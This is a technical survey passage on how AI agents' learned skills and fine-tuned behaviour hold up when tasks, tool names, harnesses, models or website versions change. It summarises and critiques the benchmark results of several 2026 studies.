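| Human-written starter skills, fixed | 32.2% | −2.4 |
| Human-written starter skills, revised after failures | 34.0% | −0.7 |
| Human-written starter skills, revised after every attempt | 35.5% | +0.8 |
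| Skills written before any attempt, fixed | 32.1% | −2.6 |
| Self-written skills, revised after failures | 32.1% | −2.6 |
| Self-written skills, revised after every attempt | 35.1% | +0.4 |

The skills tested here have deliberate gaps that the test tasks are likely to hit. They lowered success for seven of the ten models, which shows that an incomplete skill can be worse than none. The result doesn't show that expert instructions are useless, since fixed human-written skills helped in SkillsBench, where they closely matched their tasks.

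Skills written before any attempt raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 4.4 points but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 11.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly with most kinds of stored experience, which suggests that a model must reach a certain level of ability before it can judge when stored advice applies.

### Differences between environments

Scores varied far more between environments than between types of memory. The easiest and hardest environments were 42.1 points apart on the test tasks, while the best and worst conditions in the table above were about 5 points apart.

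In the data environment, agents passed 69.8 per cent of the shortcut tasks but only 4.5 per cent of the composition tasks. Lei and colleagues conclude that resisting shortcuts and combining skills are different capabilities. But both figures average over every condition, including agents with no skills, so they reflect the agents and the tasks and provide little evidence about whether learned skills are robust or combine well. Each figure also comes from just five tasks, attempted many times. Two of the five composition tasks require three skills each, and five unusually hard tasks would be enough to explain the gap.

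In the email and scheduling environment, no condition produced any successes on composition, so those tasks can't show whether a skill helps. Agents in the web-service environment passed 84.7 per cent of the context-shift tasks, which leaves little room for improvement. An average over all six environments therefore includes some tasks that could hardly have shown a gain from skills.

### Why records did better than skills

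The raw-trajectory control gave agents trimmed records of their earlier attempts in the same family. It had the highest average success on replay, shortcut tasks, composition and the test tasks overall. GPT-5.4 did better on the learning tasks and on replay with self-written skills revised after failures than with these records, but worse in all three test roles.

Lei and colleagues conclude that the Skill Author discards information the agent could have used. In the pagination family, a record might include a real reply from the service, with its field names and an error partway through the list. A skill might reduce this to "validate each page before adding it", which is correct but leaves the agent to work out again what a valid page looks like.

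This conclusion is stronger because the records contained less information than the evidence the Skill Author received. They kept only the first 4 and last 8 events, plus any with errors or other signals, and left out the model's reasoning. They also came only from the task's own family. For the pagination family's composition task, an agent with records saw nothing about retries, while an agent with skills could also read the library's retry skill. Agents with records still scored higher on composition, at 25.7 per cent, compared with 22.0 with no skill and 21.0 with self-written skills revised after failures.

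Other details weaken it. An agent with records could receive three, each up to 8,000 tokens long, which is much more text than a typical skill contains. The harness also picked records from the correct family, whereas an agent with skills had a library covering the whole environment. Each condition had its own learning phase, so the skills and the records came from different attempts at the same tasks. The Skill Author was also following instructions not to store the steps of any single attempt, and different instructions might have preserved more.

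Even so, the records gave only a 2.9-point benefit over no memory. *ContinualSkillBench* reports a similar but weaker pattern, in which giving agents their earlier work and feedback as context did about as well, on average, as maintaining explicit skills. Skills can still be useful because they are shorter than such records, and a person can read and correct them.

### More updates and larger libraries

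Calling the Skill Author after every attempt worked better than calling it only after failures. For self-written skills, average success rose from 37.0 to 40.7 per cent on context-shift tasks, from 38.3 to 41.0 on shortcut tasks and from 21.0 to 23.7 on composition. One likely reason is that, under the failure-only rule, an agent that passes the enriched and variant tasks never triggers a revision, so its skill reflects only the canonical task. Calling the Skill Author after every attempt also lets it learn from successes.

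With constant updates, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain on replay shrank from 13.3 points to 1.1, and the average on shortcut tasks was still 2.7 points below that of agents with no skills. Lei and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more updates cover more situations but also add details that matter only to one task.

They also tested whether the skills were too short by requiring every revision to add or update a script, a reference document or a template, which made the libraries grow. The extra material sometimes helped. On the test tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent with self-written skills, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 35.6 to 40.0 with human-written starter skills. But GPT-5.4 fell from 40.0 to 34.4 with starter skills, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 36.7 to 27.8 with self-written ones. Gemini 3 Flash's composition success also fell, from 30.0 to 13.3.

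Averaged over all ten models, the larger libraries did slightly worse than the ordinary ones in both cases, so lack of space probably doesn't explain why records did better than skills. The Skill Author could store more, but it didn't reliably choose the details that later tasks would need. The ordinary version already let it add files freely, so this comparison tested the effect of forcing it to add them, even when it had nothing useful to add.

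### A second pass over the same tasks

In the original protocol, the agent goes through the learning tasks once. In real use, an agent would keep updating its library with experience, often from similar tasks. Nie and colleagues imitated this by having an agent with a finished library repeat the learning tasks in the same order. They compared an ordinary second pass with one that used SkillEvoReg, a method for preventing a library from fitting its learning tasks too closely.

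SkillEvoReg adapts three techniques from the training of neural networks:

- It hides a random part of the library while the agent attempts a task and the Skill Author proposes a change. It then restores the hidden part and applies the change to the full library. This discourages updates that depend on the exact wording of existing skills.
- If an update makes the library grow too much, a model reviews the new passages and can keep, merge, rewrite or delete them. It may edit only those passages and closely related ones.
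- It takes an earlier task that both the old and new versions can handle, and adds a complication aimed at whatever the update changed. If the old version scores at least 0.8 on the harder task and the new one scores at least 0.05 lower, a model repairs the update once.

The package-version runs described earlier came from the last of these checks. The old version scored 1 and the new one 0.8, which exposed a fault in a rule the update had just added. Unlike the benchmark's shortcut role, this check tests a particular skill for weaknesses, and it compares two versions on the same task.

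The table gives the results, with each frozen library tested twice.

| | One pass | Two ordinary passes | Second pass with SkillEvoReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 40.0% | 38.9% | 42.2% |
| Context shift | 36.7% | 40.0% | 31.7% |
| Shortcut | 40.0% | 35.0% | 41.7% |
| Composition | 18.3% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| All test tasks | 31.7% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| Library size, in tokens | 30,828 | 36,921 | 34,847 |

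More experience did not produce a generally better library. The ordinary second pass raised success under context shift but lowered it on shortcuts and composition, while SkillEvoReg did the opposite. The overall rates differ by less than 4 points, so a single average would have hidden these changes.

Agents using the SkillEvoReg library solved 8 of the 30 composition tasks in both tests. Those using the ordinary two-pass library solved 4 both times, and those using the one-pass library solved 6 in one test and 5 in the other. Agents retrieved the required skills on every composition task in all three conditions, so the difference probably comes from what the skills contained, how the agents used them, or chance.

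Chance is hard to rule out because Nie and colleagues produced only one library per condition. Repeating the test shows how much that library's score varies, but not how much the score would change if the library were learned again. In their spreadsheet experiments, they took a skill after six rounds of updates and continued from it twice with fresh updates. After two more rounds, one version scored 59.25 per cent and the other 50.00. That 9.25-point gap is larger than the 8.4-point composition gain over the one-pass library.

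The libraries also differ less on partial credit. The average score on the test tasks was 0.830 after one pass, 0.826 after two ordinary passes and 0.827 with SkillEvoReg. On composition alone, the SkillEvoReg library scored 0.828 and the one-pass library 0.825. The extra tasks passed may be a real gain, but the work was only slightly better by the benchmark's own scoring. The comparison also has no agent without skills, so it can rank the three libraries but can't establish whether any of them produced a skill gain.

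Nie and colleagues used a proprietary model that they don't name, and the ten models in the original experiment are all older than GPT-6 Astra. *EvoSkill3D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write code to build 3D models, includes GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark has separate phases for learning skills, transferring them and combining them. On the composition tasks, learning from experience raised GPT-6 Astra's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 10.4 per cent compared with the same agent without that learning. For an agent using a DeepSeek model, F1 fell by 1.1 per cent. These are relative changes in a quality score, so they aren't comparable with the percentage-point changes in success above. But they suggest that the older models' losses on composition are not inevitable, and that an agent's ability to combine what it has learned still depends heavily on the model.

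## Changing tool names, formats and the harness

Suppose the agent in the issue-count example learned to call a tool named `list_issues`, and the service's developers later rename it `fetch_tickets`. The tool still takes a page number and returns the same issues, and its description still explains what it does. An agent that learned what the tool is for should adapt once it reads the new tool list, while one that only learned to write `list_issues` will keep getting errors. Both could have scored the same before the change, so renaming the tools is a simple way to tell them apart.

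### Renaming the actions

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this test for skills stored in a model's weights. In trajectory-SFT (supervised fine-tuning on trajectories), developers train a weaker model to imitate records of a strong model working through many tasks. They often test the trained model with the same action names that appear in those records, so a higher score may mean that the model learned what the actions do, or that it memorised what to type.

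PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation) puts a small translation program between the agent and its environment. The program replaces the action names in the instructions and replies that the agent reads, then translates the new names back in the agent's calls before passing them on. The environment, tasks, effects of each action and scoring stay the same, and the agent still gets a description of each action. If the agent uses an old name, the program rejects the call and can give the new name.

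Each environment has two sets of new names, as in these examples from AgentGym, a collection of agent tasks.

| Environment | Original | Synonym | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, an online shop | click | press | z2 |
| ALFWorld, a simulated household | go to | navigate to | z1 |
| ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory | pour | decant | z19 |

The synonyms still give a clue to the meaning, and several reviewers checked that each one described the same action without making the task easier or harder. The symbols give no clue, so the agent has to use the description. If an agent scores lower only with symbols, it may rely on names more than on descriptions. A lower score with synonyms is better evidence that it depends on the exact original words.

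Gu and colleagues applied PIPE to 16 environments, ten from AgentGym and six from a similar collection, AgentBench. The same test would work for a text skill such as the pagination file. It takes four sets of runs, covering the old and new tool names with and without the skill. The file should stay unchanged, so that it still tells the agent to call `list_issues`. The test then shows whether the agent can carry out the procedure with the renamed tool, or whether the outdated instruction makes it do worse than an agent with no skill.

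### What fine-tuned agents lost

The largest losses were on AgentBench's version of WebShop, which scores how well the chosen product fits a shopper's request. The AgentLM models in the table are versions of Llama 2 (2023) fine-tuned on AgentBench trajectories. Agent-FLAN (2024) was also trained on AgentBench. The GPT models are "untrained" only in that they didn't have this fine-tuning.

| Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
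|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |

AgentLM-14B had the best score with the original names and lost nearly all of it when two words changed. But it scored 38.0 on database tasks with the original names and 38.3 with either replacement, so its fine-tuning didn't make it sensitive to new names on every task. GPT-5-mini had no AgentBench fine-tuning, yet its score fell almost to zero with symbols, so new names can greatly lower an agent's score even without that fine-tuning.

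Gu and colleagues give no scores for Llama 2 before its fine-tuning. The GPT scores come from different models, so they can't show how much of AgentLM's ability came from the fine-tuning or how much of that gain survived.

In the AgentGym experiment, Gu and colleagues tested four open models from 2025, two sizes each of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, before and after fine-tuning them on AgentGym trajectories. We can therefore treat the fine-tuning as a skill and calculate its gain for each set of tool names. The table gives the gains for Qwen3-14B.

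| Environment | Names | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Original | 9.6 | 88.9 | +79.3 |
| | Synonyms | 9.4 | 84.0 | +74.6 |
| | Symbols | 9.7 | 81.8 | +72.1 |
| ScienceWorld | Original | 54.6 | 81.2 | +26.6 |
| | Synonyms | 51.2 | 65.5 | +14.3 |
| | Symbols | 50.3 | 54.5 | +4.2 |
| ALFWorld | Original | 50.5 | 55.0 | +4.5 |
| | Synonyms | 49.0 | 44.0 | −5.0 |
| | Symbols | 45.0 | 36.0 | −9.0 |

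On WebShop the model kept more than 90 per cent of its gain, so it had learned how to shop and not just which commands to type. On ScienceWorld it kept about half of its gain when the new names were synonyms and 16 per cent when they were symbols. On ALFWorld fine-tuning improved performance slightly with the original names and reduced it with the new ones.

The other three models followed a similar pattern, with some larger losses. All four fine-tuned models lost between 21 and 31 points on ScienceWorld, averaged over the two sets of new names, but still did better than before fine-tuning. On ALFWorld they lost between 14 and 24 points. Before fine-tuning, the same models' scores changed by at most 7 points in these two environments. Their scores were less consistently stable in other environments. For example, Gemma 3 4B fell from 28.3 to 11.6 on WebShop with synonyms before fine-tuning.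 Four of the AgentGym environments have only 20 or 25 test tasks, so one task is worth 4 or 5 points and most of the score changes there mean little.

The rejected calls suggest that the fine-tuned models kept using the old names. On ScienceWorld with synonyms, Gemma 3 4B made an average of 13.2 rejected calls per task after fine-tuning, compared with 0.15 before. In one WebShop run, an agent wrote `click[delft]`, was told in an error message to use `press`, and then wrote `click[xx-large]`.

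Symbols are sometimes an easier test than synonyms. On AgentGym's WebShop, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B scored 75.0 with symbols and 50.6 with synonyms. It called tools by their old names about four times per task with synonyms and almost never with symbols. Perhaps `press` was similar enough to `click` that the model fell back on the old name, while `z2` forced it to read the instructions.

Gu and colleagues suggest that models memorise names when they have to learn many actions from limited data. ScienceWorld has 26 actions and ALFWorld has 13, while WebShop has only two, and AgentGym supplies 3,930 training trajectories for it. AgentBench supplies only 351 for its own version of WebShop, where AgentLM's performance collapsed. If the explanation were right, a weather environment with 19 actions and 311 trajectories should have been among the worst affected, but its fine-tuned models lost no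 more than some untrained ones. This is weak evidence against the explanation because the environment has only 20 test tasks. However, the explanation itself rests on a comparison of environments that differ in many other ways.

The length of training also affects how well a model handles new names. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over a set of trajectories, its score on database tasks at first rose with the original names and fell with the new ones. Later passes narrowed this gap, but on ScienceWorld it remained throughout. A developer who picks the version that scores best with the original names may therefore pick one that depends heavily on them.

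In the February 2026 preprint of *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu and colleagues wrote that trajectory-SFT "inherently induces interface shortcuts". In the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they say only that it can increase reliance on the old interface and that agents' performance drops sharply in several environments. The narrower claim fits the WebShop and database results better. The models tested are now well behind the frontier, so the sizes of these losses may not apply to current ones.

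### Measuring a preference for the old names

A lower score after tools are renamed shows that an agent has trouble with the new names, but not that it would choose the old ones if both worked. To measure this preference, Gu and colleagues let the agent use either name and counted how often it used each. They call this measure Interface Reliance.

The obvious measure is the number of calls with the original name divided by the number with the synonym. If an agent never uses the synonym, this means dividing by zero, so they add a small constant α to both counts. The ratios then have to be averaged across tasks. An ordinary average would be biased. If an agent uses the original name twice as often in one task and half as often in another, its preferences cancel out, but the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. The logarithms of 2 and 0.5 do cancel, so Gu and colleagues average the logarithms and convert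 the result back into a ratio:

Interface Reliance = exp(average over tasks of log((original calls + α) ÷ (synonym calls + α)))

This is the geometric mean of the ratios. A value of 1 means no overall preference, and a value above 1 means the agent favours the original names. The table shows the calculation for three tasks with α = 1.

| Task | Original calls | Synonym calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
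| A | 9 | 0 | (9 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1) = 10 |
| B | 4 | 1 | (4 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | (2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 1) = 1 |

The three ratios multiply to 25, and the cube root of 25 is about 2.9, so after smoothing, the agent uses the original name nearly three times as often on a typical task. The ordinary average would be 4.5, mostly because of task A. For the same counts, Interface Reliance is about 3.8 with α = 0.5 and 2.2 with α = 2, so values are comparable only when α is the same.

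An agent may also favour whichever name comes first in its instructions, so Gu and colleagues run every task twice, once with each order. They describe two ways to combine the runs: averaging the counts before taking logarithms, or averaging the logarithms. If an agent's counts are (9,0) in one order and (1,1) in the other, the first method gives a ratio of 4 and the second gives 3.2, so anyone repeating the test should state which method they used.

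On ScienceWorld, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had values between 0.2 and 0.9 before fine-tuning and between 2.7 and 7.7 afterward. The highest value with α = 1 was 15.5, for the mid-sized AgentLM on AgentBench's ALFWorld. The renamed words there are the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", which mark the parts of the agent's reply, so that result shows that the model relied on an output format rather than on the names of household actions.

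On AgentBench's WebShop, Interface Reliance is 1.00 for the mid-sized AgentLM and 0.93 for AgentLM-70B, which suggests no preference for the old names, yet both models' scores fall sharply in the test that bans those names. The reliance test still allows the old names and lists them beside the new ones, so the agent may be able to tell what `select` does from seeing `click` listed as another name for it.

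An agent with a strong habit can also score near 1. Suppose an agent always uses the name that comes first, making nine calls with the original name in one run and nine with the synonym in the other. Each name averages 4.5 calls, so Interface Reliance is 1. A task in which the agent makes no valid call with either name also contributes a ratio of 1. Gu and colleagues published counts of rejected old-name calls only for AgentGym, so the cause of AgentLM's collapse remains unclear.

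The score is more useful than Interface Reliance for deciding whether a skill will survive a renaming, because it shows whether the agent can work without the old names. Interface Reliance helps explain a drop in the score, and it can give a warning while both the old and new names still work.

### Descriptions, parameters and extra tools

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, October 2026) tested three kinds of change that developers make besides renaming tools. It used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 300 dialogues from DICE-Bench, each requiring one correct tool call. The examples in the table apply these changes to a tool that lists issues.

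| Change | Example | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Description | An old example mentions a field that no longer exists | 1.3 points |
| Schema (the argument format) | `per_page` becomes `page_size` | 0.7 points |
| Candidate set (the available tools) | A similar tool, `search_issues`, joins the list | 4.7 points |
| All three | | 5.0 points |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that adding tools does more damage than rewording descriptions or renaming parameters. The design favours that result. Each of the 300 dialogues originally came with only one tool, so a misleading description couldn't make the model pick the wrong tool, whereas adding a second tool could. The changes were also mild, and a fall of 0.7 points is only two dialogues. A misleading description might do more harm in a large catalogue of similar tools.

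They also tested a repair method, SchemaShield-Lite, which needs no training. An ordinary program checks each call's tool name, required fields and argument structure against the current tool list. If a call fails this check, the model receives the call, a list of its errors and the tool's current definition, and gets one chance to correct the call. If the call didn't name a tool, the model first has to choose one from the tool list.

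| | DICE-Bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the changes | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| Accuracy after repair | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| Failures due to the changes that repair fixed | 19 of 22 | 33 of 45 |

The 200 questions from BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, had stronger changes, with three extra tools instead of one. In a separate set of runs, a second attempt without the error list raised accuracy to only 72.7 per cent on DICE-Bench and 61.0 per cent on BFCL, so the error list accounts for most of the improvement.

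Some of that improvement has nothing to do with the changed interface. On DICE-Bench, repair corrected 29 answers, but the model had also got 10 of those wrong with the original interface. On BFCL, it was 12 of 45. Chattopadhyay and colleagues didn't apply the repair to the original interface, so they can't separate greater robustness from a general gain in accuracy. A fair test would compare the model with and without repair on both interfaces.

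On BFCL, preventing errors worked about as well as repairing them. In another set of runs, presenting each tool in a standard layout before the model's first call raised accuracy on the changed interface from 64.0 to 81.0 per cent.

Repair helped some models more than others. On BFCL, it raised a larger Qwen model's score from 63.5 to 84.5 per cent, but Llama 4 Scout started at the same score and reached only 66.5, largely because it often failed to name a tool. The changes lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by just 2.5 points, so there was less to repair.

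None of these agents had a stored skill, so the study measures how agents handle changed tools, not whether a skill survives. It is still relevant because a harness with this kind of checker could hide that a skill's calls are out of date. The agent would copy an old parameter from the skill file, receive an error and correct it, and the final score would not show the problem. Testers should therefore count repairs as well as successes. A checker also can't detect when a skill makes only valid calls but does the wrong thing, such as when the pagination skill stops after page 1.

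### Moving a skill to another harness

Moving the pagination skill from Codex to Claude Code may change the tool names, the call format and the instructions around the skill file, even if the file itself stays the same. *SkillBuffBench* explains that the harness determines which folders it searches for skills, how it presents their descriptions and how many fit in the context. Claude Code also reads standing instructions from CLAUDE.md, while Codex reads them from AGENTS.md, so a project note that supports the skill in one harness may be missing in the other.

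PIPE changes only the tool names, so the cause of any drop in performance is fairly clear. Changing the harness alters many things at once, which makes a drop harder to explain. It therefore makes sense to test a skill with renamed tools in the same harness before moving it to a new one.

*SkillBuffBench* is designed to separate the effects of harness and model by running every model in every harness. It covers four harnesses (Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode and Ginkley) and 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. With three skill conditions, memory on or off, four tasks and three repeats, there are 3,168 planned runs. The study will compare harnesses only with the same model, and models only in the same harness.

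The benchmark also gives every harness an equivalent set of tools for each task and switches off any tool that only one harness offers. Otherwise, a harness with better built-in tools might seem to benefit less from skills because it needed them less. This makes the comparison cleaner but less like ordinary use, where a skill has to work despite differences in tools. The benchmark has a published design but no published results, and four research tasks in materials science and biology will be a narrow basis for general claims about harnesses.

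*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two harnesses. The method improves a single skill file in small steps. An agent attempts a batch of training tasks with the current file, and a second model uses the results to propose a limited number of edits. The edited file is kept only if it scores higher on a separate set of validation tasks. The final scores come from a third set of tasks.

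Yang and colleagues used this method in Codex and in Claude Code, then moved each finished file unchanged to the other harness. The agent used GPT-5.5 throughout, so a change of model can't explain the results.

| Task set | Learned in | Tested in | No skill | Moved skill | Skill learned there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | Codex | Claude Code | 22.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| Spreadsheets | Claude Code | Codex | 27.5 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
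| Mathematics | Codex | Claude Code | 40.8 | 42.4 | 56.5 |
| Mathematics | Claude Code | Codex | 35.2 | 48.0 | 78.4 |

Every moved skill did better than no skill, by 1.6 to 59.7 points. The next table compares each gain with the gain in the harness where SkillOpt produced the skill and with the gain from a skill learned in the new harness.

| Skill | Gain where learned | Gain after move | Share of its own gain retained | Share of the gain from a skill learned there |
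|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, from Codex | 57.5 | 59.7 | 104% | 102% |
| Spreadsheets, from Claude Code | 58.3 | 43.6 | 75% | 76% |
| Mathematics, from Codex | 43.2 | 1.6 | 4% | 10% |
| Mathematics, from Claude Code | 15.7 | 12.8 | 82% | 30% |

The last row shows why both percentages are useful. The mathematics skill from Claude Code kept most of its benefit when it moved to Codex. But a skill learned in Codex would have given more than three times as much benefit there, so Codex users would still have good reason to learn a new one.

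On spreadsheets, skills written by human experts scored 37.1 in Claude Code and 50.7 in Codex, far below the moved skills, which were learned from experience in a different harness. On mathematics, the human-written skills scored 44.0 and 48.8, slightly above the moved skills.

It isn't clear why the mathematics skill from Codex lost almost all its benefit when it was moved, but chance may be part of the reason. SkillOpt's results on these questions are sensitive to small choices. When Yang and colleagues varied only the number of attempts per update, outside either harness, the mathematics score ranged from 53.2 to 62.9. Repeating the learning process several times in each harness would show how much of the loss is due to the move.

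The spreadsheet skills may have transferred well because they depended little on the harness. Yang and colleagues attribute the large gains on such tasks to strict rules about procedure and answer format, which are the same in Codex and Claude Code. SkillOpt also placed the skill file beside the task in both harnesses, in the same folder arrangement. The results therefore show that a skill's content can transfer, but not that an agent in a new harness would find the skill in a large library and open it.

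### When the model changes too

Many studies run each company's model in that company's own harness. For example, *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of writing skills with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT 5.2 in Codex. Skills from a method called Memento raised the average score by 4.6 points in the first pairing and lowered it by 9.4 in the second. The model, the harness or both could be responsible. The skills also differed, because each model wrote its own.

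A skill's gain can change with the model even when the harness stays the same. *optimize_anything* (2026) describes skills for working on Bleve, a software library for search. In Claude Code, they raised Haiku 4.5's success rate from 79.3 to 98.3 per cent and Sonnet 4.5's from 94.8 to 100 per cent. Sonnet gained 5.2 points and Haiku 19.0, mainly because Sonnet had so little room to improve. If each model had run in a different harness, the gap of nearly 14 points could easily have looked like an effect of the harness.

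*SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests more broadly whether skills transfer between models. Its system compares a model's successful and failed attempts at similar tasks, drafts a skill from the differences, and tests it on further tasks. The system accepts the skill only if the skill fixes sufficiently more tasks than it breaks. Ma and colleagues then gave skills derived from each of six models to the other five on four benchmarks, for a total of 120 comparisons. In each comparison, they measured how much the skill improved the receiving model's score over its score without a skill.

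The moved skill raised success by more than 5 points in 42 per cent of the comparisons and lowered it in 30 per cent. When the system rejected a skill, Ma and colleagues counted the result as no change. Their figure of 70 per cent "non-negative" results includes these rejections, so it is a generous measure of how often skills transfer.

Skills drawn from the strongest models' attempts were not always the best for other models. On ALFWorld, the most useful skills on average came from the attempts of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model. GPT-5.4-Mini wrote all the skills from the six source models' attempts, so the results may differ if each model writes its own.

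These comparisons show why it is hard to attribute a loss to the harness when the model has also changed. If moving a skill to another model lowers success in 30 per cent of cases, a loss could occur even when the change of harness is harmless. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that the model can matter more than the harness. One spreadsheet skill added 21.1 points for GPT-5.4, 9.4 for GPT-5.4-mini (45 per cent of the original gain) and 3.0 for GPT-5.4-nano (14 per cent). The spreadsheet skills that moved between harnesses with GPT-5.5 kept at least 75 per cent of their gain. These were different skills, so the comparison is only suggestive.

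To separate the two effects, a tester needs both models in both harnesses. The table gives invented skill gains for such a test.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 points | 18 points |
| Model B | 12 points | 5 points |

In the full table, switching from Codex to Claude Code reduces the gain by 2 points with model A and by 7 with model B, so the skill depends more on the harness when model B uses it. Someone who tested only model A in Codex and model B in Claude Code would see the gain fall from 20 points to 5 and might attribute the whole drop to the harness. Measuring all four gains takes eight sets of runs, because each gain requires runs with and without the skill.

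## Changing the website or the software version

A new version of a website can change the menus, layout, order of steps and code behind every button at once. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) gives the example of opening the commit history (the record of code changes) of a project on GitLab, a software-development site. In version 15.7, the user clicks a link that reads "48 Commits". Version 16.11 has a "History" button instead, and version 18.9 moves that button. A skill whose code clicks the old link will fail on both newer versions, even though the commit history is still available.

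### Keeping the task the same

A new version can also lower an agent's success for reasons that have nothing to do with its skills. The developers may have removed a feature, or the testers may have loaded different data. Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, therefore keep four things fixed when they change a site:

- the goal, so the instruction asks for the same result
- the entities, such as the projects, products and user accounts involved
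- the functions, so every operation the task needs is still available
- the success criteria, so the automatic scorer accepts equivalent results on both versions

For the issue-count task, this would mean that both versions contain the same project with the same 60 issues, both can list them, and "60" is the right answer in both.

The benchmark has 355 tasks on three systems that Chen and colleagues host themselves, so nobody else can change a site during the test.

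| System | Used for | Original site | Evolved site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Software development | Version 12.0.0 | Version 16.0.6 |
| Magento | Running an online shop | Version 1.9.3 | Version 2.4.6 |
| WordPress | Publishing | News Portal theme | Twenty Twenty-Four theme |

They moved the GitLab data through a controlled upgrade and loaded the same shop into both versions of Magento. WordPress gives the cleanest comparison because only the theme changes and both sites use the same database. For every group of tasks, people checked that the scorer rejected near misses, such as a form the agent had filled in but not saved, and that at least one solution existed under every condition.

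Chen and colleagues call the move from the original site to the evolved one contextual shift. They also test two other changes on each version. In perceptual shift, a program changes fonts, spacing and button styles after the page loads, and removes or rewrites the hidden labels that a script might use to find a button. In execution shift, a full-screen pop-up blocks every click until the agent closes it. They test each version without these changes, with the altered appearance and with the pop-up, which makes six conditions.

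The benchmark measures the success rate, the number of steps and skill calls per task, and the share of skill calls that fail.

### Four learning methods on a changed site

Chen and colleagues tested Agent Workflow Memory, Agent Skill Induction, SkillWeaver and WALT. SkillWeaver explores a site by itself, practises what it finds and writes functions for it. WALT turns a site's features, such as search, into tools with defined inputs. Each method learned on the original site. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three models from 2025: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

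| Method | Original | Original, altered look | Original, pop-up | Evolved | Evolved, altered look | Evolved, pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Skill Induction | 53.7 | 48.8 | 24.4 | 41.8 | 33.2 | 15.8 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 50.1 | 43.4 | 22.5 | 41.3 | 37.7 | 16.9 |
| WALT | 46.8 | 43.5 | 25.5 | 41.2 | 32.7 | 19.1 |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1 | 28.8 | 15.6 | 17.8 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| Average | 46.4 | 41.1 | 22.0 | 35.5 | 29.4 | 15.4 |

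On average, the new version, which meant four major releases of GitLab and a rebuilt Magento, lowered success by 11 percentage points, and the altered look lowered it by 5 or 6. The pop-up had a larger effect than either, lowering success by 20 points or more on both versions. With both versions and all four methods pooled, success was 41.0 per cent on clean sites, 35.2 with the altered look and 18.7 with the pop-up. The average number of steps rose from 8.5 on clean sites to 9.4 with the altered look and 12.0 with the pop-up, and the share of skill calls that failed rose from 9.8 per cent to 16.7 and 27.6.

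To see how the runs failed, Chen and colleagues looked at Magento tasks that GPT-5 mini with Agent Skill Induction solved under the easier condition but failed under the harder one. On the evolved site, the agent often finished early with a wrong answer. For example, one task asked for the total payment on the last five completed orders. On the original site, the agent opened the order list and answered correctly in five steps. On the evolved site, it reported an outdated figure in a single step, without finding the page where the orders now were.

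With the other two changes, agents that failed mostly got stuck in loops. With the altered look, 9 of 10 failed runs used up all their steps. In one, the filter for order status had become a table heading, and the agent kept trying to select an option from it. With the pop-up, 26 of 29 failed runs used up all their steps. One agent, which had to find reviews containing the word "decent", noticed that something was wrong and asked whether it could proceed, but never closed the pop-up.

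### How much of the fall belongs to the skills

An agent with no skills would probably have had that last failure too. Chen and colleagues attribute the falls to learned skills failing to carry over to changed conditions. To test this, they would need to run the same agents without their libraries on both versions, but they report no such runs.

The counts of skill calls suggest that much of the fall in success has little to do with the skills. Agent Skill Induction made 0.18 calls per task on the original site and 0.05 on the evolved site with pop-ups. Even if every call came from a different task, at most 23 per cent of tasks involved a skill call on either site. Success fell by 38 points, so at least 15 of those points must come from tasks on which the agent called no skill on either site. The real figure is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that every task with a skill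 call went from success to failure. By the same calculation, at least 12 of the 28 points that WALT lost come from tasks without skill calls.

The counts are less conclusive for the move to the clean evolved site. Agent Skill Induction lost 12 points there, and up to 28 per cent of the tasks could have involved a skill on at least one of the two versions, so the skills could in principle account for the whole loss.

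The results for individual models also suggest that the agents themselves struggled. Claude Haiku 4.5 made only 0.05 skill calls per task, yet its success rate, averaged over the four methods, fell from 45.1 per cent on the original site to 32.0 on the evolved site and 9.9 with pop-ups added. GPT-5 mini made 0.80 calls per task, and its success rate fell less, from 46.3 to 38.7 and 20.2. Haiku still had some stored experience to work from, because the averages include Agent Workflow Memory, whose text workflows need no calls.

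SkillWeaver is the most likely case of skills doing harm. Its agents called an average of 1.35 skills per task, and moving to the evolved site halved their success. Yet only 2 per cent of the calls on that site failed, perhaps because a function can do the wrong thing without raising an error. SkillWeaver also runs in its own harness and had the lowest starting score, so it is hard to compare with the other methods.

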